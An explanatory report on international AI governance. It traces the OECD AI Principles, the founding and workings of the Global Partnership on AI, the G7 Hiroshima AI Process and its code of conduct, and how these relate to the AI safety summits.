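# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process and the Global Partnership on AI, and how they relate to the AI safety summits

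## The G7, the OECD and the AI summits: background

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence is an international body in which governments and outside experts work on the responsible development and use of AI. Fifteen founding members launched it in June 2020. In July 2024 it merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries. The partnership now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, and an expert community of more than 500 specialists, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. This report shortens its name to "the Global Partnership" because EU lawyers use the abbreviation GPAI for "general-purpose AI".

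The Hiroshima AI Process is a set of voluntary texts on advanced AI, with a reporting scheme. The Group of Seven (G7), an informal club of seven wealthy democracies and the EU, began it in May 2023 under Japan's presidency to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" (Government of Japan, 2024). Its main text is a code of conduct listing 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Since February 2025 those organisations have been able to publish their answers to an OECD questionnaire on how they apply the code. Governments outside the G7 can declare their support by joining a Friends Group. *Understanding the Hiroshima AI Process* (Terakawa, 2026) put participation at 66 countries and 38 organisations.

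The AI summits are a series of international meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Later summits were held in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and the next will be in Geneva in June 2027. Governments, AI companies and researchers attend, and each summit so far has ended with a declaration that governments could choose to sign.

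The Global Partnership, the Hiroshima process and the summits are different kinds of thing, so they can't all be judged by how often they meet or whether they have a work programme. The Global Partnership is a standing body. Countries apply to join, new members commit to dues of €20,000 a year, and a Plenary of all members meets twice a year to approve the work programme. The Hiroshima process has no membership of this kind. It consists of documents and a way of reporting on them, and a company can take part by filling in the questionnaire without attending a meeting. A summit lasts a few days and leaves behind only declarations, promises and side projects.

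Every G7 country belongs to both the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. China belongs to none of the three, but it did sign the Bletchley declaration. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the declaration as the first major international one on AI safety signed by both the United States and China.

### How the G7 works

The G7 countries are France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada. The group has no charter and no secretariat, according to *What Does the G7 Do?* by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. One country holds the presidency from January to December, sets the agenda and hosts the leaders' summit. The presidency rotates in the order listed above, according to *The G7* by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate most of the substance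 before the summit. The presidency can also convene ministers between summits. France did so on 20 October 2026, when digital ministers met online to discuss AI security and the protection of young people, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

The G7 issues statements that have no legal force but do have political weight. *The Group of Seven*, from Germany's Federal Ministry of Health, attributes this weight to the members' combined political and economic clout, which leads many other countries and international organisations to look to G7 decisions. The seven members had about 45 percent of the world economy in 2025, according to CFR.

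This arrangement makes it easy to start a project but hard to sustain one. Japan began the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and handed over the presidency seven months later. On the normal rotation, it will not chair the G7 again until 2030. If the next host has other interests, the project drops off the leaders' agenda, and the G7 has no permanent staff of its own to continue the work.

Italy, the next G7 host, continued the work. During its 2024 presidency, the G7 negotiated the scheme by which companies report on the code. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced the final version in *News & Updates* on 26 December, five days before Italy's term ended. The scheme opened on the OECD's website on 7 February 2025, when Canada held the presidency. The OECD has permanent staff, so it can keep the scheme's questionnaire running whoever chairs the G7.

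OECD staff cannot provide the backing of heads of government, though. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 G7 summit produced a joint communiqué, the general document in which leaders usually renew their support for such projects. In 2026 they issued separate statements on single topics instead. The United States hosts in 2027, so it will decide how much space AI gets on the agenda.

### The OECD and its AI Principles

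The OECD dates from 1961. Its members compare their policies, collect comparable data, review one another's performance and agree on common standards, usually by consensus. A Secretariat under a Secretary-General does the work between meetings. The members include all the G7 countries but not Brazil, China or India.

The most important standard for this report is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually called the OECD AI Principles. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society worked out its scope in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted it that May. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes countries outside the OECD such as China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it.

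The first half of the text contains five principles for anyone who builds, deploys or operates AI:

- *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.* AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities.
- *Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.* These apply throughout a system's life, and there should be safeguards such as human oversight.
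- *Transparency and explainability.* People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should get enough information to challenge its output.
- *Robustness, security and safety.* Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.
- *Accountability.* Organisations should keep track of the data, processes and decisions behind a system, and manage risks at every phase.

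The second half recommends that governments invest in AI research, foster the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their rules to work together across borders, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally.

None of this is very demanding. The text contains no test that a system must pass and no threshold above which extra duties begin, and many clauses have qualifiers such as "as appropriate" or "where technically feasible", so it would be hard to show that a government had breached it. But its generality has helped it last, and the five principles kept their basic shape through two revisions. In November 2023 the OECD revised the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). In May 2024 it added passages on misinformation, on misuse and on overriding or shutting down systems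 that misbehave.

A country outside the OECD can adhere to the Principles, which means formally committing to them. The OECD's *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017) describes the procedure for similar Recommendations, including one on internet policy from the same committee that later proposed the AI Principles. The government writes to the Secretary-General. The Secretariat informs the committee in charge, then gives the External Relations Committee time to object, usually 15 days. If there is no objection, the Secretary-General confirms the country's adherence by letter. For the internet Recommendation, nobody reviews the applicant's actual policies, and the steps for AI are presumably much the same.

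According to the OECD (2024), eight non-members had adhered to its Recommendation on AI by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) put the number at ten. Adding the 38 members gives 48 adherents, but the OECD's overview of the Principles gave 47, perhaps because it was out of date.

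Countries that want to join the Global Partnership must now adhere first. They must also show that they promote responsible AI and can nominate competent experts. These rules apply to new members, and India, Serbia and Senegal already belonged to the Global Partnership at the time of the merger. None of the three is among the eight countries above. If the count had risen only to ten by June 2025, and Saudi Arabia was one of the two additions, at least two of the three had still not formally adhered.

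### Voluntary commitments, treaties and laws

Nearly everything that the Global Partnership, the Hiroshima process and the summits have produced is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise by a government or company that no court can enforce and that carries no legal penalty if broken. Any force such a promise has comes from reputation, pressure from peers or customers, or a duty to report that makes backsliding visible.

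The OECD's Decisions bind every member that did not abstain. Its Recommendations, which include the AI Principles, are not binding, but they express a political commitment and carry an expectation that adherents "will do their best to implement them". The Digital Policy Committee must report to the OECD's Council on how adherents are implementing the AI Principles, within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that. This monitoring is weak, but it is more than most summit declarations provide for.

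A treaty binds states under international law, and joining one can be laborious. A government can adhere to an OECD Recommendation, such as the AI Principles, by writing a letter, but to join the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention it must first persuade a working group to admit it. The group often requires a country to change its laws beforehand, for instance to make bribing foreign officials a crime. Even a country with the right laws can be refused if existing members see no mutual interest in admitting it. Once admitted, the country must complete its domestic procedures and deposit a formal instrument of accession, and the Convention takes effect for it 60 days later.

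Domestic law binds companies and individuals directly. A legislature passes it, and regulators and courts apply it within their territory. EU law is grouped with domestic law here because the EU's AI Act places duties on companies that want to sell AI in the EU, and authorities can fine companies that ignore those duties. A company that declines to answer the Hiroshima questionnaire faces no such penalty. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026) compares version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the EU's rules and presents the two as complementary.

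A document's wording usually shows its legal status. The New Delhi summit declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with "We reaffirm our shared interest and common responsibility", which expresses shared intent, whereas a treaty would specify what each party shall do.

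G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima code for companies, which can choose whether to apply it. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the Seoul summit, the companies made the promises themselves.

Wording from voluntary texts can end up in law. The OECD says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their legislative or regulatory frameworks and guidance. Definitions are easier to adopt than obligations, so this is evidence of influence on terminology more than on what companies have to do.

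### Frontier models and advanced AI systems

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images, whereas a chess program can only play chess. A model that was at the frontier when the Hiroshima process began in May 2023 is far behind the frontier in December 2026, so a promise about "frontier models" applies to a different set of models each year, even if its wording stays the same.

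The Hiroshima process uses the term "advanced AI system". The OECD defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A chatbot is a system in this sense, consisting of a trained model and the software, filters and interface around it. The Government of Japan explains "advanced" by example, with the phrase "such as generative AI", which leaves the limits of the category unclear. Every frontier model would presumably qualify once built into a product, but many less capable generative systems might too. A company could therefore reasonably be unsure whether the code is meant for it.

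### Who hosts the AI summits

The UK hosted only the first of the AI summits on its own. In April 2018, a House of Lords committee had suggested holding a global summit on the ethical use of AI in London by the end of 2019. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, the UK did not host one until November 2023, at Bletchley Park, by which time ChatGPT had increased worries about catastrophic risks. The UK then co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea. France led the summit in Paris and India the one in New Delhi, and Switzerland will host one in Geneva.

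Like the G7, the summits depend heavily on the next host, but they have no fixed membership or rotation. Other bodies also meet at them. The New Delhi summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026, according to the OECD's (2026) programme, and ministers from the Global Partnership held their own Council meeting there on the last day (OECD, *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India*, 2026).

### Timeline, 2018 to 2027

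| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | Canadian–French mandate for an International Panel on AI |
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles |
| June 2020 | Global Partnership on AI |
| May 2023 | G7 Hiroshima summit; Hiroshima AI Process |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima code |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework |
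| May 2024 | Revised OECD AI Principles; Hiroshima Friends Group; AI Seoul Summit |
| July 2024 | Merger of the Global Partnership with the OECD's AI work |
| February 2025 | Hiroshima reporting framework, version 1; AI Action Summit, Paris; Partners' Community |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| March 2026 | Friends Group meeting, Tokyo |
| May 2026 | Hiroshima reporting framework, version 2.0 |
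| June 2026 | G7 summit, Évian-les-Bains |
| 20 October 2026 | G7 digital ministers' meeting, online |
| 9 November 2026 | Joint declaration on the Paris call for AI safety and security |
| June 2027 | AI summit, Geneva |
| 2027 | G7 summit, United States |

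## 2018–2023: how the Global Partnership on AI was founded and what it did

### The proposal for an international panel

The Global Partnership grew out of a plan for a different body, a panel of experts that would study AI for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) studies the climate. President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed the panel in March 2018, when he released his country's AI strategy, according to United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*. Canada, which held the G7 presidency that year, took up the idea. On 7 June 2018, shortly before the G7 leaders met, ministers of the two countries jointly called for it in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They wanted an "international study group" that would become a global point of reference for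 research on AI and its consequences. It would include government experts and people from science, industry and civil society, supported by a small permanent structure. The ministers wrote that the group "must be able to work independently".

The IPCC is a United Nations body that reviews published research on climate change rather than doing its own. Its authors judge how firmly the research supports each conclusion and write reports whose summaries governments approve line by line. Those reports gave climate negotiators a common set of facts, and United Nations University credits the reports with laying the groundwork for the Paris Agreement. The university argues that AI is similarly complex and uncertain, so a similar panel could supply facts and benchmarks for measuring progress.

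The analogy is weak because climate scientists publish most of what they know, while AI companies may not. Speakers at an October 2023 forum noted that a few large private companies do most AI research and development, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023). A panel that could read only published work would miss much of what those companies know about their own systems.

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and ministers of both countries announced a mandate for the International Panel on AI, as they now called it, at a G7 conference in December 2018. Under the text that Trudeau published, the panel would analyse AI to guide governments' policies and the responsible adoption of the technology. It would also follow the work of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN, and look for gaps. Its scope ran from scientific advances and economic change to human rights, geopolitics and cultural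 diversity. The panel would write its reports and assessments "at the request of its members". Governments also commission the reports of the IPCC, the panel's model, but this arrangement somewhat weakened the promise of independence, because experts could not count on being free to raise a subject that governments would rather avoid.

On 16 May 2019, Canada and France released a draft declaration of ten shared values, including human rights, transparency and the protection of democratic institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use of* (2019). Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest. The French government's draft fact sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, contained the strongest commitment for participating countries, which would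 "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. This was much weaker than a promise to follow them, although a government that ignored a report would have had to explain why.

Some scientists doubted that governments would let such a panel work without interference. In *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), the journal *Nature* urged that the panel be free from undue influence and properly supported.

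### Why the United States objected, and why it joined

Canada and France had planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019. According to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, one of the leaders there did not want to join, so they only acknowledged the proposal. Simonite's WIRED article *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (2020) described the United States as the only holdout among the seven.

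Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told him, "Our concerns are that the group could be too heavy-handed." She thought it unethical to hold AI back so much that nobody would want to use it. She also said the new body would duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that the United States had endorsed and did not find too restrictive.

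The panel could not bind a government or regulate a company, as Simonite pointed out, so the complaint about heavy-handedness was odd if taken literally. It could restrict AI only indirectly, through advice that governments later turned into rules, but this is roughly what the French wanted. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, told WIRED that to keep a Chinese model of AI-assisted population control out of Western countries, "you need to set up some rules that must be common". At the 2019 summit, France also spoke of a long-term role for the body in "proposing guidelines", according to *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings. So the Americans had some reason to suspect that the body would do more than study AI. Their point about duplication was stronger, and critics were still making it four years later.

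The United States reversed its position in the last week of May 2020, while it held the G7 presidency. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, presented the decision mostly as a response to China. Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) reports that he accused the Chinese government of twisting AI in ways that conflict with the values of the United States and its allies. He compared the partnership to a 2019 meeting in Prague where the United States and 31 other countries agreed on security standards for 5G networks, and said that both projects aimed to limit Chinese companies' expansion abroad. In his view, the pandemic had made the matter more urgent because China was tracking its citizens with software that gave each a colour-coded health score. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an extract from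 a newspaper opinion piece from the same week, described a choice between respecting rights and using AI for authoritarian ends.

Kratsios gave a second reason to the Associated Press, in a story that Inquirer Technology ran as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). He said that a year of negotiation had changed the group's scope, and that the Americans had pushed hard to establish that it would not be a "standard-setting or policy-making body". This change probably mattered more than China did. O was already making the argument about China in January, when the United States was still refusing to join, and the Americans' objection to rules had delayed an agreement. The founding documents also fit Kratsios's account, since they gave the group a narrower job than the 2018 mandate had.

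Brookings attributes the change of name to US membership, saying that the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. But the founders were already using the new name almost nine months before the United States agreed to join. On 6 September 2019, the Government of Canada (2019) referred to the Global Partnership on AI, "formerly known as" the international panel. If American dislike of the IPCC was the cause, the founders must have changed the name in the hope of persuading the United States to join. Brookings also mentions US support for placing the secretariat at the OECD, but FCC Singapore notes that Macron had announced that arrangement in October 2019, which was also before the United States joined.

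### The launch, and what had changed

Fourteen countries and the EU launched the Global Partnership on 15 June 2020. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU was still completing its formal accession, and the OECD had not yet finalised its agreement to host the secretariat, according to footnotes in GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

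In the statement, the founders took the OECD AI Principles as their shared basis and set out to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" by supporting research and applied projects. The statement left out the phrase about guiding policy development, which had been central to the 2018 mandate. GPAI's revised *Terms of Reference* (2022) stated explicitly that the body would apply the OECD Principles "rather than" develop high-level norms or policy, and would stay out of national defence.

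| | Proposed panel, 2018–2019 | Global Partnership, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Analyse AI to guide policy and responsible adoption | Put existing principles into practice through projects |
| Main outputs | Reports and assessments for members | Reports, software tools, datasets and an annual report by experts |
| Choice of work | Members request reports; the experts work independently | Experts propose projects; governments approve them |
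| Duty on governments | "Consider and advance" the panel's conclusions | None; ministers welcome and discuss the experts' annual report |

The 2022 terms commit the Global Partnership to assess information about AI on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis" and to cover "options for adaptation and mitigation". Both phrases also appear in the governing principles of the IPCC, the climate panel, where "adaptation" means coping with a warmer climate and "mitigation" means cutting emissions. Those two terms make less sense for AI, and the shared wording looks like a leftover from the original plan.

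The experts were only partly independent of governments. They took part as individuals and were solely responsible for what they wrote. Every publication carried a notice of whose views it represented, and another that the Global Partnership was separate from the OECD. But governments approved the themes, the projects and the appointment of experts. Governments also approve IPCC summaries, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. The Global Partnership's ministers never endorsed reports in this way. This left the experts free to write what they liked, but it also made it easy for governments not to act on their work. The idea of an IPCC-style assessment returned with the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit.

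### Membership, and the absence of China

In November 2020, GPAI (2020) promised that its next wave of members would include emerging and developing countries. A government that wanted to join sent a letter of intent and confirmed that it shared the values in the OECD AI Principles. It didn't need to adhere formally to the OECD's text and could instead endorse the same wording in an annex to GPAI's rules. Existing members then considered the applicant's record on responsible AI and the expertise available in its region. Admission required a two-thirds majority, under the procedure in GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021).

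By 2023 the partnership had 29 members, including the EU. Comparing the founders with the full list in Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* gives 14 newcomers: Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland, Senegal, Serbia, Spain, Sweden and Türkiye. Brookings calls the near-doubling of membership the partnership's most demonstrable success and an impressive diplomatic achievement at a bad time for multilateral projects. However, eight of the newcomers belong to the EU, whose own seat already represented them to some degree.

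Membership was officially open to all countries, but China had little reason to apply and little chance of being admitted. In 2019 it had joined the other G20 leaders in welcoming AI principles based on the OECD's. But the G7, to which China does not belong, had put the partnership together, and the United States, the most reluctant founder, had joined to counter China. Cédric O had also used China as his example of what common rules should prevent. The entry test covered an applicant's efforts to advance AI that respects human rights, and two-thirds of the members would have had to agree that China passed it.

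China's absence weakened the partnership's claim to be a global point of reference. Its like-minded members could agree on projects more easily, but they could not use the partnership to discuss AI risks with China, the only country that came close to the United States in developing AI.

### How the partnership worked

Ministers or their deputies made up the Council, which took the main decisions. It first met on 4 December 2020. Trudeau and Macron opened the meeting, and the UN's culture and education agency, UNESCO, attended as an observer, as India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer* reports. A Steering Committee of governments and outside experts turned the Council's direction into a work plan.

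A Multistakeholder Expert Group of 100 to 150 people did the substantive work. Each member government could nominate some of them, and from 2021 others could nominate themselves. They worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The responsible AI group also had a subgroup on the pandemic. The best-known recruit was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reported in 2020 that he had agreed to co-chair the responsible AI group.

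Two support centres assisted the groups. CEIMIA, a non-profit in Montréal, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and Inria, the French national institute for digital research, supported the other two from Paris. The secretariat at the OECD served the Council and the Steering Committee but, under the GPAI terms, took no part in the technical content of the experts' work.

Under the 2022 rules, a working group proposed each project, the Steering Committee fitted it into an annual plan, and government officials approved the plan. At least three experts then led the work. They sent a draft to the Steering Committee and to officials for comment, and the wider expert group reviewed the result before it reached the Council. Ministers could then issue a public statement or a recommendation based on it, but they did not have to reply.

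The 2022 revision also shifted power towards governments. Outside experts had previously held six of the 11 seats on the Steering Committee, which could set up working groups and assessed applications for membership. After the revision they held six of 12, and a new Executive Council made up only of government representatives took over both tasks. Governments that felt the partnership was too far from their needs may have wanted this. The change moved the partnership further from the independent group of 2018.

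### Who paid

Members paid for the secretariat through voluntary contributions, which were expected to be equal under the 2022 rules. The centres received none of this money and relied on their hosts. According to a Government of Canada announcement, the federal government had promised up to C$10 million over five years for the Montréal centre, and Quebec had promised a grant of C$5 million. The hosts expected to benefit in return. Under the same announcement, the centre was to analyse how Canada could better commercialise and adopt AI, and Quebec's minister spoke of expanding the province's "power of influence".

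Governments paid for their officials' travel. The experts were unpaid for the six to eight hours a month that GPAI expected of them and had to find their own travel funding, though they could ask their governments or employers for it.

Projects depended on small sums from the centres and on whatever else their organisers could raise. By March 2024, according to its *Activity Report* (2025), CEIMIA had taken part in 28 projects, some for the Global Partnership and some of its own. It had put in just over C$3.5 million of seed money, or about C$125,000 a project, and had attracted a further C$7.7 million from other sources. The largest amounts came from governments. The United Kingdom gave C$3.3 million for work on data justice and data trusts and C$2.1 million for a database to support carbon neutrality, and Singapore gave C$1.5 million for privacy technology.

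### Three projects

The work on data justice and data trusts, which the United Kingdom funded, best fits the partnership's stated purpose. Data justice concerns who gains and who loses when organisations collect and use data about people. In a data trust, trustees look after data on behalf of the people it describes and decide who may use it and for what. The OECD AI Principles advise governments to consider promoting data trusts but do not explain how to set one up. The project's experts tried to fill this gap with work on sharing data for collective benefit. On data justice, they produced tools for assessment and implementation, with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries. CEIMIA counts the adoption of outputs among its measures of success, but names no government that changed a law or created a trust as a result of this work.

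Singapore paid for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies. These are methods for analysing data without exposing individual records, for example by computing on encrypted data, or by adding random noise to results so that nobody can use them to identify a single person. They could let hospitals in several countries study a disease together without handing over patients' files. The project delivered an introductory technical demonstration, which CEIMIA describes as the first by a multilateral collaboration. It showed that partners in different countries can run such a system, but several more steps would be needed before a health ministry could use one.

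The third effort was the response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. US officials asked for a quick analysis of how generative AI would add to existing problems. Inma Martinez, who chaired the expert group, called the centres and working groups together in January 2023, and they held a "town hall" between experts and governments on 15 May. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) lists the issues raised there, including copyright, misinformation, and whether large language models need broader requirements because people can use them in so many settings. The experts also proposed SAFE, a joint project on generative AI across all four working groups, and recommended mechanisms for detecting AI-generated content on social media. At the G7's request, they then addressed the concerns that the Hiroshima process had raised, and they presented their responses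 at a UN forum in Kyoto on 9 October 2023.

In the same report Martinez made the boldest claim for the partnership's influence, writing that experts had presented some of this work to the US Congress and the European Commission, and that it had "been incorporated into Executive Orders and AI directives". She didn't name the orders or directives. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with detecting AI-generated content, but many other people had been recommending that by then, and the EU's main AI law is a regulation, not a directive. The claim may be true of some passage, but without a citation it's impossible to tell whether the experts changed what a government did or merely agreed with it.

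There are other reasons to read the partnership's accounts of itself with care. In September 2023 CEIMIA and Inria organised a two-day workshop in Montréal, where governments and experts designed future projects together. CEIMIA includes AI and the environment among its themes, but according to GPAI, the organisers cancelled the climate change track because too few participants were interested. Nearly 110 people attended, including 59 government delegates from 18 countries but only 19 of the partnership's roughly 150 experts.

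### What critics said, and the replies

The most damaging criticism was that the partnership had little effect on policy. Brookings traces this to a misunderstanding from the start. Many experts joined expecting to make policy recommendations, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that policy was a job for officials and that the experts should supply practical tools. According to Brookings, this led to frustration among the experts and "a dearth of useful outputs".

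Practical tools need users just as recommendations do, and the partnership could not name many. Defenders could answer that it shouldn't be blamed for making no policy when its rules forbid it to. They could also point out that the experts delivered 18 projects in 2023 alone, and that CEIMIA's 28 projects had yielded 50 outputs, 34 of which it classed as real-world and applied. But these figures don't show how much the outputs were used. The chair of the expert group seems to have seen the problem by November 2022, when the experts' annual report from GPAI included an appeal to members and experts to use it "to solidify a meaningful partnership".

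Funding was a related problem. To attract members, the founders had given the impression that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Brookings blames the resulting uncertainty for high staff turnover and a loss of early momentum, and estimates that a new international body needs at least US$5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. It adds that governments find it nearly impossible to fund centres that belong to another government. The British and Singaporean grants to Montréal suggest that this is overstated, but they were for particular projects and did not give the partnership as a whole a predictable income.

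The rules provided for an OECD representative in every working group, partly to prevent duplication, and the secretariat passed information between the two organisations. These arrangements could stop two teams from writing the same paper, but they couldn't give the partnership a role that the OECD lacked. While the partnership was still getting established, the OECD's own network of AI experts helped to produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and work on tracking AI incidents, which were the kind of practical aids that the partnership existed to provide. Brookings notes that experts who wanted to see results gradually moved towards the OECD. Its commentary favours the OECD throughout and appeared after the 2024 merger had settled the matter, but the record supports it on this point, and Parker's objection of January 2020 proved largely right.

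Other members also felt that the body belonged to Canada and France. All four working groups depended on centres in those two countries, and only Canada, France and the OECD were parties to the agreement under which the OECD hosted the secretariat. The 2022 rules partly addressed this by letting research institutes in other countries support individual projects.

Few developing countries took part. None of the 28 member countries in 2023 was low-income, Senegal was the only member in Africa, and Singapore was the only one in Southeast Asia. The experts acknowledged the problem in their 2023 report, writing that "more countries should be represented", especially poorer ones. Professions were unevenly represented too. Science supplied 56 percent of the experts, industry 21 percent, and trade unions 2 percent, or about three people, although one of the working groups was on the future of work.

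The partnership tried to widen its reach. From 2022, one government seat on the Steering Committee was reserved for an emerging or developing country, and members pledged to help such countries with travel costs. CEIMIA spent more than C$950,000 of its seed money on projects for low- and middle-income countries and funded 12 researchers from Latin America and the Caribbean, Africa, Southeast Asia and Oceania. Thirty-five of its 203 international partnerships were with organisations in those countries. These measures brought more people into the projects but gave their governments no vote in the Council.

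### New Delhi, December 2023

India, the lead chair for 2023–2024, hosted the partnership's annual summit in New Delhi in December 2023. By then it was unclear whether the partnership could continue in its existing form. The three-party agreement on its secretariat expired that month, and members had spent part of the year trying to negotiate a replacement. They failed, according to a concept note by GPAI (2024), and settled for a six-month extension.

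At the summit the members agreed on a third support centre, for work on generative AI, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology in Tokyo. The ministers also welcomed India's proposal for a small working group on the partnership's future. Eighteen of the 29 members joined it. They had until 30 June 2024 to decide whether to take the secretariat out of the OECD or to merge the whole partnership with the OECD's work on AI.

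## 2023: what the Hiroshima process asks of AI developers, and who has joined it

### How the G7 negotiated the texts

The Hiroshima process began while the Global Partnership's experts were still working out how to respond to ChatGPT. On 29 and 30 April 2023, the G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, and promoted "responsible AI". The Washington Post reported that they agreed on five principles for AI and other new technologies: the rule of law, respect for human rights, due process, democracy and using opportunities for innovation. None of the five required developers to change how they tested or released models.

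Three weeks later the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima. According to Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), they told ministers to set up a working group that would discuss generative AI by the end of the year, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership. They suggested governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics. The code that the leaders welcomed five months later covers weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, none of which were on this list.

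The OECD sent G7 members a questionnaire to find out what worried them, and published the answers in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which it describes as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. The governments' main concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. They also hoped for higher productivity, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. Only G7 members answered, so the report records the priorities of governments, not those of developers or independent researchers.

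On 7 September, the G7's digital ministers (2023) met online and endorsed the OECD's findings. They decided to deal with developers first and write principles for everyone else later, calling a code of conduct for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". They also published ten draft principles for developers.

The governments changed this draft over the next seven weeks, mostly by widening it. They extended the first principle, on safety measures, from the period before deployment to the whole life of a system. They added incident reporting to the principle on sharing information, and wrote an eleventh principle on data, privacy and intellectual property, topics the ministers had left for further discussion. But they also weakened parts of the text, calling for watermarking only "where technically feasible" and replacing "alignment with" recognised technical standards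 with adoption "where appropriate".

Leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the guiding principles and the Hiroshima code on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. They also told their ministers to finish a wider framework by the end of the year and to consult developing countries on it. The ministers endorsed that framework on 1 December. On 6 December the leaders urged everyone involved in AI to support the principles and the code, according to Digital Policy Alert.

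In their December statement, ministers of the G7 (2023) wrote that the result showed "democracies can act quickly". The work took just over six months, partly because no parliament had to approve the Hiroshima texts and the negotiators could borrow much of the content. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication, but it binds companies, and legislators had to agree on every duty in it.

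### The four parts of the framework

The ministers called the package the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It consists of:

- the OECD's report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI;
- the guiding principles, in one version for developers and another for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI;
- the Hiroshima code, for developers only;
- "project-based cooperation", meaning joint research and trials.

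The main joint project was the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, in which the OECD, the Global Partnership, UNESCO and others would test ideas for countering disinformation. The ministers particularly wanted to evaluate ways to identify where content came from and to label content made by AI. They also listed two arrangements between some members, which made this part of the framework look fuller than it was. One was between the United States and the EU on AI research, and the other was between the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada on AI for development.

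The Global Partnership attended the ministers' meetings in September and December as a partner, alongside the OECD. The ministers gave it some of the practical work and especially welcomed projects that its planned Tokyo centre would support. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025) includes the leaders' October statement in its account of the centre's origins.

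The Global Partnership's role in monitoring shrank between October and December. In the October code, governments promised to develop monitoring tools in consultation with "the OECD, GPAI and other stakeholders". The December work plan repeats the promise but names only the OECD. The ministers gave no reason, but the Global Partnership's members were failing to agree on its future that month, which would have made it a risky choice for a long-term task.

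### The code: testing before release and monitoring afterwards

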